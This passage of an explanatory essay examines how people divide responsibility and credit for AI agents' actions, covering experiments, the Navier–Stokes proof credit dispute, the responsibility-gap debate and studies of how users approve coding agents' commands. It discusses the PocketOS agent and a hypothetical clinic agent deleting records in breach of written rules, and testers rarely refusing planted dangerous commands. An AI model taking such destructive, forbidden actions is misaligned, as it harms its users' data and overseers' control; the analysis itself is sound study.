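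The researchers think this happens because people see an AI as constrained by its instructions and role, and so assume that the human made the real decisions. They tested this in the second study by asking participants how autonomous each team member was. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share by 12.2 points on average, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. The other 6.8 points, more than half of the increase, remained unexplained.

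The fourth study tested whether people gave the AI less responsibility because they saw less of a mind in it. They rated the AI's mind about 3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 to 5.0 for a human colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Joo had found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI gave it a larger share of responsibility, but the incidents in Joo's study had no human teammate who could have made the decision instead.

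The evidence that autonomy is a better explanation than mind perception is weaker than it seems. Participants rated autonomy right after responsibility, on the same kind of slider, so some may have repeated their first answer or justified it, as Alicke would expect. They rated the teammate's mind in a different study and on a different scale, and no study compared the two explanations directly. The researchers released their data but did not preregister any of the studies, which would have committed them to an analysis in advance.

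With the slider, as with Joo's percentages, people also divide a fixed total, so a larger share for the human might only mean that they blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a colleague. Awad's separate ratings of cars suggest this. If so, "AI-induced human responsibility" may often be leniency towards the AI.

Giving the human a larger share of the blame is not obviously a mistake either. The researchers treat an even split as the correct answer because the story incriminated nobody. But an employee has professional duties and can report a problem to a manager, and participants could sensibly assume the AI had less freedom to do so. They would be wrong if the AI had been approving loans on its own and the employee only had time to glance at them.

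### Does blame follow control?

People may blame whoever seems to have been in control. That would explain why they blame both autonomous machines and the humans beside them, and it fits a good deal of the evidence. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more when it chose to hack the bank than when its user ordered the hack, and they blamed a person more than an AI for playing the same part. Awad's participants blamed whichever driver made the only mistake. In the loan studies, people saw the human as more autonomous and assigned the human more responsibility.

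But at least three findings contradict the rule that people assign blame according to control. The Dutch participants recognised that some drivers were less able to take control but did not blame them any less for it. Franklin's participants blamed a machine driving alone more than a human driving alone, although both had the same control over the car. In Awad's study, people blamed the machine less when its partner was human, although it made the same mistake with the same controls whether its partner was human or not.

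Adding duty to the rule fixes its first failure. People may blame whoever was supposed to be in control, and care less about whether they actually were. The Dutch participants often gave reasons like this, saying for example that the driver had chosen to use an automated car and should have read in the manual that it needed supervision. Duty might also explain Awad's result, though not Franklin's, if people think a human driver has obligations that a machine can't have and hold the machine less accountable when a human driver is present. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of driving, but they had no data that could settle this.

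If duty affects blame more than ability does, a user who formally approves each of an AI agent's commands could get most of the blame even when the commands come too fast to read. An observer might know how independent the agent was and still blame the user too much. These experiments didn't vary duty and ability separately. A simple way to do so would be to tell participants that a woman in the car had either agreed to supervise it or was only a passenger, and that she had either ten seconds or half a second to reach the brake. According to the path model, people would blame her for failing to stop the car only if she had both the duty and the time.

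## Who gets the credit when an AI agent does well

People need not divide credit for a good result the way they divide blame for a bad one. Many people blamed Crane for leaving a powerful key where the PocketOS agent could find it. But if the agent had fixed the credential mismatch without causing damage, few would have praised him for the repair.

### Why credit is harder to earn

In 2023 Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues gave a reason for the difference in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. Someone can deserve blame for a harm through carelessness alone, but deserves credit for a benefit only if they put in some effort, show some talent or give something up. A user who publishes a language model's text without checking it can therefore be to blame if the text does harm, but deserves little credit if it helps people.

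Some writers expect AI to create "achievement gaps", in which AI systems produce good work that nobody can claim as an achievement, while people still answer for the bad work. The argument is strongest for a user who types a short prompt and accepts whatever comes back. But choosing a worthwhile task, dividing it up and rejecting poor results all take skill, and a user who does them well deserves some credit. An observer who overestimates an agent's autonomy is likely to overlook that work.

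Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to disclose how they used a model and to attach the prompts and output, as they did for their own article. But if authors get less credit and no less blame when they disclose this, they have a reason not to. Readers would then underestimate how much the model did and give the author too much credit.

### Robin's blog post

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore in mid-2023. Each participant read one version of a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post by hand from information online, or generated it with either a standard language model or a personalised one trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation.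 Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

| Change compared with writing by hand | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

People in all three countries gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for working by hand. Using the model made no reliable difference to blame in the US or China, and increased it in the UK. (A programming error spoiled the by-hand versions in Singapore.) These changes are better evidence for the asymmetry than the overall ratings, because people gave more blame than credit in every version, including the one without AI, and they answered different questions about blame and credit.

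The personalised model restored most of the lost credit. Robin got 14 to 18 points more with it than with the standard model in the UK, the US and Singapore, while the 5-point difference in China could be due to chance. Robin put no more work into the post, but participants apparently counted the earlier writing as a contribution. Credit therefore seems to depend partly on whose past work a machine draws on, as well as on how much it does unaided.

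Chinese participants also blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for people's experience of AI and attitudes to it. Earp and colleagues suggest some people may have suspected errors or biases in Robin's own past work.

### A tool or an artist

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, over 40 times its estimate. Christie's said the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". The Paris collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it. Obvious kept all the money, although it had apparently reused, with light changes, code published by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old.

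Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based two experiments on the sale. Participants rated how responsible five parties were for an AI-generated picture:

- the AI itself
- the artist, who trained the algorithm
- the curator, who chose the picture and took it to auction
- the technologist, who created the learning algorithm
- the crowd, whose work the algorithm learned from

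In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

The first experiment appears to have had about 130 participants, based on the published statistics. Those who scored above the median in seeing the AI as human gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. The link was clear when the picture led to a fine (a correlation of 0.50) but weak when it sold well (0.21, which could be chance). Seeing an AI as human may therefore affect blame more than credit.

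In the second experiment, with about 320 people, one group read a description of the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other read a description of it as an artist that acted independently. The test statistics imply that the "agent" description raised the responsibility participants assigned to the AI by about 0.3 standard deviations and to the technologist by about 0.35, and lowered the human artist's by nearly 0.4. Participants also divided $400,000, as an award or a fine, among the four human parties. Those who read about an agent assigned less of it to the artist and more to the technologist. Both groups still assigned the largest share to the artist, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

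This is a rare case in which a person's separate rating fell as the machine seemed more independent. But the story also gave the artist a smaller part, working alongside a machine that acted for itself instead of using a tool, so readers had a reason to give the artist less credit. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed the AI's behaviour and the human-like language describing it at the same time. The pattern was similar for sales and fines, so it is not limited to credit. The experiment adds the finding that talk of an "agent" can lead readers to assign more responsibility to the people who built it and less to the person who used it.

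### Credit for a warning that worked

People sometimes give an AI more credit for a success than blame for a failure. Longin and colleagues tested stories in which a driver crashed and versions in which the driver avoided the crash. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated an active AI warning system 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed. The driver's rating hardly changed. People rated the AI well below the driver after a crash, but roughly level with the driver (about 14 points higher) when the crash was avoided.

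The researchers call this an outcome bias because the AI gave its warning either way, but it could also be reasonable. If a driver crashes despite a warning, the driver failed even though the system worked, whereas a warning before a safe escape probably helped.

People held the driver less responsible when the system was active than when it was inactive, by 43 points for an avoided crash and 28 for a crash. Help from a machine may reduce users' credit for good outcomes more than their blame for bad ones, but the margins of error overlap. The follow-up with a non-AI warning system covered only crashes, so it can't show whether people would have praised a simple buzzer as much.

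### Users judging themselves

Robin's readers had nothing to gain from their answers, but users who judge their own work do have something to gain. Self-serving bias is people's tendency to take responsibility for their successes and attribute their failures to something else. Applied to AI, it predicts that users will take the credit when their work succeeds and blame the AI when it fails.

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar tested this by asking 31 college students to search for three hidden treasures with the help of a phone app. The researchers introduced the app as an intelligent teammate. After the search, they gave each student a randomly assigned rank, either 1st or 68th out of 74 players.

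Supposed winners reported more control over the game than losers, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Winning or losing made no significant difference to how deliberately students thought the app had acted. Less sociable students claimed more control after a win, as the theory predicts, but they also saw less intention in the app after a loss, the opposite of scapegoating it. Among more sociable students, winning or losing mattered less or had the opposite effect.

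With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real bias. It also asked people about feeling in control of the game, which is different from claiming credit for it. Someone just told that they came 68th might sensibly conclude that they had little control.

In the loan-team studies, people held themselves more responsible for a mistake when their teammate was an AI, which also counts against the idea that users simply blame the AI. But nobody asked those participants about a success. The evidence for self-serving bias in people who work with AI is therefore partial at best, and very little of it covers users whose agents do well.

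### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call blowup. OpenAI's system proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

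Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that about 10,000 agents worked "largely autonomously" for 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also called the agents autonomous, but said OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a good deal of human direction. Staff chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents proved blowup for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others, including the group that found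 the proof.

People therefore set the goal and steered the search, while the agents worked out the mathematics, exchanging 2.7 million messages. "Found by 10,000 agents" is accurate about who did the labour, but it leaves out that people directed the search and where the main idea came from.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years on an unusual strategy of layering infinitely many well-behaved solutions to form a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's effort relied heavily on their work and apparently overcame the remaining obstacle. Scientific American also credits the pair with the approach the AI used. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the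 problem, called them the heroes of the story.

In the AI art experiments, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are most like the crowd, whose work went into the machine and who got the least credit under either description. OpenAI is in a better position than the human artist was, because it both built the agents and directed them. If people give it less credit as the user, they may give it more as the developer.

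### Buckmaster's objection

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had been pursuing the same strategy with the help of several companies' models. In August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced the proof about 12 hours before OpenAI published, and credited the basic ideas to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

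Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes Buckmaster's complaint. He had put drafts of the work into Codex. When he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force, he called it "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the drafts and says he got no answer. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

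Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's staff first told him they had simply given the model the problem statement, and that he only learned how much the team had done as the conversation went on. If so, their first description made the system sound more autonomous than it was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, has called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI says that rumours of the pair's work prompted its effort, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force and says it offered them a joint announcement. At first it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a day later the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous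 two months to have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project.

The red flag is weaker evidence than it may seem. The official problem includes versions with a smooth force, and OpenAI says it assigned every version to some group of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they might have found the strategy in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. But outsiders can't check either explanation without OpenAI's records. Buckmaster has asked for an independent investigation.

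The two sides also discussed having Buckmaster write up OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off as an author, while Bubeck says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster refused. Writing up the proof could have earned him credit for a clear explanation, but not for discovering a proof he had never seen.

### Who could receive the prize

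OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the $1 million. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute would consider whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings. Under the prize rule quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the institute can mention such work in the prize citation or recommend its authors for a share of the award. The rule applies to published insights, so it fits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa better than Buckmaster and Alpöge, who published after OpenAI's agents had finished.

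The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. "We need to rethink how recognition is awarded," Martínez-Zoroa told García Bastida (2026) in the interview *Murcia mathematician behind one of the Millennium Prize problems*. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing their promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set thousands of agents on someone's problem.

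## Does real autonomy leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers hold that once a machine is autonomous enough, no person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. If that is true, and the PocketOS agent was that autonomous, then observers are right to excuse PocketOS, Railway and Anthropic because the agent acted by itself.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is. In both cases, responsibility falls on whoever had control. A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive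 waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. Nobody gave the elevator a bad command, and its manufacturer could not have predicted the wait. The error isn't an ordinary defect either, since a system can't learn by trial and error without making errors.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He thinks blaming its programmers, unless they were negligent, would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He also argues that the commander's orders influenced the aircraft but did not determine what it did, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

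The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. No human has enough control or foresight over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible.

### Negligence and the duties of a job

It is plausible that responsibility requires control and foresight only in a weak sense, because people are often responsible for harms they should have foreseen but didn't. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use Hart's example of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. Being too drunk to steer is no excuse, because a captain's job includes anticipating bad weather and obstacles.

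Defenders of the gap can accept this. Sparrow makes an exception for negligent programmers, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. But then the gap covers only harms that happen even though everyone was careful. Showing that an agent acted alone doesn't establish a gap, because someone may still have been careless.

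Kiener's account of responsibility in *AI and Responsibility* requires neither control nor foresight. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he was driving carefully. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

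He calls this a form of responsibility, but it is closer to accountability, because the driver owes an explanation even though nobody can fairly blame him for the death. People who think there is a responsibility gap can reply that there is still nobody to blame. Kiener responds that a gap exists only if something necessary is missing, and asks why anyone would need blame once people reliably explain themselves. Sparrow's paper suggests one reason, since he thinks relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A commander can give reasons for sending the aircraft, but not for its decision to bomb those particular soldiers.

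Oimann and Tollon (2024) say that researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they don't spell out their assumptions. Matthias, for instance, defines responsibility as either owing an explanation or deserving reactions such as resentment and praise. His argument about control is much more convincing if responsibility means deserving resentment than if it means owing an explanation.

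### Choices made before the harm

People may have no control over a machine at the moment it acts, but beforehand they decided whether to use it, what it could access and how much to test it.

In another of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Rubel and colleagues point out that the manufacturer might have sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. Even if nobody could have predicted the gallop, anyone who knows the toy's size, weight and speed can foresee that kind of accident.

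Matthias doubts that statistics can settle who is responsible. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular elevator won't make an error. But a deployer may only need to know the error rate. Suppose that once in every 10,000 tasks, an agent runs a destructive command nobody asked for. A company that gives it 200 tasks a day should expect this to happen about every 50 days. The company can't tell which task will go wrong, but it has good reason to keep backups where the agent can't delete them.

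Sparrow considers the reply that commanders accept the risk when they send a weapon into action, as they do with artillery that may land off target. He objects that this treats an autonomous weapon as if it were merely inaccurate. If it really chooses its own targets, he thinks, it is unfair to punish the commander for its choice. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to fully control but too immature to be responsible for what they do. But the comparison also counts against him, because an officer who sends children into battle has done something wrong before any of them fires a shot, and few people would excuse the officer because a child chose the target.

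Earlier choices don't close the gap completely. A deployer can test a system properly, restrict its access, take a reasonable risk and still be unlucky. An Oxford Uehiro Centre post on autonomous weapons finds a gap most plausible when people deploy a weapon without knowing that it could commit a war crime. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, suggests that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. This partly meets Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person would have agreed to it, but their responsibility would come from that agreement, not from any wrongdoing.

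### Could the machine be responsible?

Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires a kind of suffering that would move us. If we later found that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person whose death mattered as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose.

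Companies are a problem for this argument, because people blame them and courts fine them even though a company has no feelings of its own. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, with a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company can pay compensation and change how it works, and the PocketOS agent could do neither. For now, group agency is a better reason to hold Anthropic, Anysphere or Railway responsible as companies than to hold the agent responsible.

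*Uncovering the gap*, a paper on AI ethics, argues that the responsibility gap comes down to one of two problems, depending on how one understands AI agency. One is the old problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. The other is whether a collective can itself be responsible. Either way, the machine's independence would not by itself show that nobody is responsible.

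### Too few responsible people, or too many

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor with two dying patients, for example, may have time to save only one. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel guilty and others may blame her. She could hand the decision to a colleague, but then the colleague would bear the burden. A machine would presumably not suffer from making the choice. But people get this benefit only if they accept that no one is responsible for the outcome.

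He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and wants open discussion before anyone hands a decision to such a system. If serious harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims. He also warns that rushing to fill a responsibility gap can lead people to blame a scapegoat, such as the human in Elish's moral crumple zone. His argument would not excuse the PocketOS deletion, because the deletion did not resolve a conflict between obligations.

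Kiener thinks the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. In one of his examples, an engineer's software makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener argues that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash.

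He borrows a point about blame from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, that adding another wrongdoer does not make the others less responsible. If that is right, researchers who make people divide 100% of the blame build a mistake into the question.

Kiener says this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but picking out a few arbitrarily is unjust. That is a serious problem for a car with hundreds of engineers, testers and suppliers behind it, but less serious for PocketOS, where about half a dozen parties had fairly distinct jobs. An investigation could also find some of them at fault, which would be a good reason to single them out.

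### Three ways to lose the same records

To see what an agent's autonomy changes, suppose an AI agent deletes a dental clinic's appointment records. The office manager is the user, the clinic is the deployer and a software company is the developer. In the first version, the manager orders the deletion because she mistakes the records for spare copies. In the second, she asks the agent to free up storage space, and it chooses to delete the records. In the third, she also tells it never to touch patient records, and it deletes them anyway.

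Kiener holds that people's duties depend on their roles. For example, users should stay alert and keep to the system's prescribed limits, engineers should build in fail-safes, and testers should try unusual situations. Applied to the clinic, this view implies roughly the following duties.

| What the agent did | User's duty | Deployer's duty | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an order | Check that the records are copies | Decide who can order deletions; keep backups | Ask for confirmation before permanent deletions |
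| Chose its own means | Say what the agent must keep | Also limit what the agent can delete | Also test how it handles vague requests |
| Broke a prohibition | Report any earlier breach she knew about | Also enforce the ban with permissions | Also test whether it obeys bans, and disclose failures |

As the agent takes over more of the decision, the manager has less to answer for, but the clinic is no less responsible. If the agent only carries out orders, the clinic can protect its records largely by controlling who gives them. If the agent chooses its own means, the clinic has to consider everything the agent can access. If the agent sometimes ignores prohibitions, the clinic needs restricted permissions, delays before deletion and separate backups in addition to written rules.

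Greater autonomy can therefore increase a deployer's duty of care. Danaher mentions researchers who compare responsibility for machines to responsibility for trained animals. The owner of a dog that ignores commands, for example, needs a better fence than the owner of an obedient one. The clinic would have this greater duty if it knew, or should have known, how the agent might behave. If the developer had assured the clinic that the agent could not break a ban, much of the responsibility would move to the developer.

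There could still be a gap in responsibility in the last version. Suppose the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and disclosed its failure rate, and the clinic had restricted the agent's access and kept separate backups, but a freak combination of faults destroyed everything. Nobody would be at fault, because all three had been careful, though they might all owe the patients an explanation, and the law might still make one of them pay. If the clinic had given the agent unrestricted access for no good reason, the agent's disobedience would not excuse the clinic.

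The PocketOS case is closest to the last version, because the agent broke a written rule. Crane is therefore less responsible as the agent's user than if he had ordered the deletion, but he is no less responsible as its deployer.

### Hiding behind the machine

People can also exploit the idea that a machine acted alone. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) describes four barriers to holding people accountable for computer systems. One is using the computer as a scapegoat, blaming it as if it were a moral actor. The others are the problem of many hands, treating software bugs as unavoidable, and companies owning software while refusing liability for it.

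Rubel and colleagues describe a related wrong they call agency laundering. In their main example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish an unpopular subject without angering the people who teach it. She has the power to abolish it herself, but she hands the decision to a committee she knows will vote her way. When the teachers complain, she says the committee made the decision.

On their definition, someone launders their agency when they meet five conditions:

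- They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
- They give another person, process or system a part in causing what happens there.
- They suggest that it has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
- They thereby obscure how much they caused the outcome themselves.
- As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of events they are responsible for.

The Houston school district, for example, used a company's secret software to rate its teachers. In the first three years, the district removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct individual scores because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone. It defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. But a student's progress depends on much more than one teacher, so this did not explain why a particular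 teacher deserved to lose their job. The district insisted that the software worked, so it was not using the software as a scapegoat.

Companies can launder their agency by appealing to the responsibility gap. If the maker of the robot toy had skipped its safety tests, then said that machine learning made the injury impossible to anticipate, Rubel and colleagues would count that as laundering. The toy's behaviour might really have been unpredictable, but the maker would be using that to avoid questions about the skipped tests.

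An observer who overestimates an agent's autonomy makes a different kind of error. A newspaper reader who thinks the PocketOS agent had a will of its own has no part in the deletion to hide. A company that sincerely misjudges its own agent is harder to classify. None of the five conditions mentions intent, and Rubel and colleagues allow that a merely negligent company can launder its agency. But they also say the department chair would have done nothing wrong if she had used a committee because she believed in shared decisions, even if she knew how it would vote. She would then owe an explanation only for setting up the committee.

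One practical test for responsibility laundering is whether a company still explains its own part. Railway's chief executive drew attention away from the company's delete command by blaming a "rogue customer AI". But Railway also publicly explained how the command and the token worked, and it added a delay. That makes it hard to accuse Railway of laundering responsibility, even if "rogue" exaggerated the agent's independence. The accusation would be much stronger if Railway had blamed the agent and not mentioned the command.

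## How misjudged autonomy changes supervision

People also misjudge an agent's autonomy before anything goes wrong, when they decide how closely to watch it and what to let it do. Someone who thinks the agent can cope alone may watch it less. Someone who feels that the agent is making the decisions may feel less responsible and let it do things they would not do themselves. Someone who thinks it is only a tool may give it too much access.

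### What drivers expect from "Autopilot"

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a survey that tested whether the name of a partly automated driving system changes how much people think it can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, ran the nationally representative phone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Each driver answered questions about two of five product names, chosen at random. The names were Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Cadillac's Super Cruise, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. All five systems can steer and control speed, but they need an attentive driver. The interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe the systems.

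According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other driver-assistance systems. More people also thought they could safely read a book or send a text while using Autopilot. Six percent thought they could safely nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

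The name clearly made a difference, but drivers may have known Autopilot from news about Tesla, so the survey can't separate the word from the product's reputation. Blander names didn't remove the problem either, since up to a third of drivers still thought they could let go of the wheel. (With Super Cruise they would have had a point, because it checks the driver's eyes instead of their hands.)

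IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a reminder, and it could escalate to stronger warnings, an emergency slowdown and a lockout. The researchers tracked how often drivers triggered each of these, and IIHS concluded that drivers soon learn to get around such limits. A companion study of Volvo drivers also linked partial automation to more distraction.

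This behaviour is hard to attribute to a mistaken belief. A driver who has learned how long they can keep their hands off the wheel before the car responds understands at least that part of the system quite well. Such drivers may overestimate Autopilot, or they may know its limits and be bored.

### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

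California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the judge's findings that Tesla had broken state law, but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla had already switched to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

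Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued Autopilot altogether in the US and Canada. Tesla also sued the California DMV on 13 February to overturn the false advertising ruling. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla objects in its court filing to being portrayed as a fraud. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Californians bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims.

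The DMV had to decide whether the marketing was misleading, not whether it made drivers less attentive. Comparing drivers' behavior before and after the name change wouldn't settle the second question, because Tesla withdrew the feature along with the name, and either change could have affected how they drive.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents leave better records of supervision than cars do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch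 of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, not less. They let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong, instead of checking every step in advance. That is plausible, because approving commands is only part of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that their oversight begins while they configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they verify the results. A developer who keeps an agent away from live data and reads its plan carefully may have more control than one who approves a hundred commands in a row.

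But interruptions are an imperfect sign of careful supervision. In about 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported less favorable figures on manual approval. Users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Approving 97% of requests could be sensible if nearly all of them are safe. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session,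 but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The result is strong evidence that an approval can involve very little supervision, although Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approvals with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. The decline within a session looks more like fatigue or habit than growing trust in the agent's abilities.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison doesn't prove that the automated check is safer, because users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work. But it doesn't support the idea that fewer human approvals mean more damage.

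*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, as one would expect if they thought the agent could handle them.

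However, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices were more likely to approve actions this way, so ignorance of the risks is not a good explanation for their lack of scrutiny. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and have more requests to get through.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegating to a machine might also change what people are willing to have done on their behalf. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that made cheating profitable. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six.

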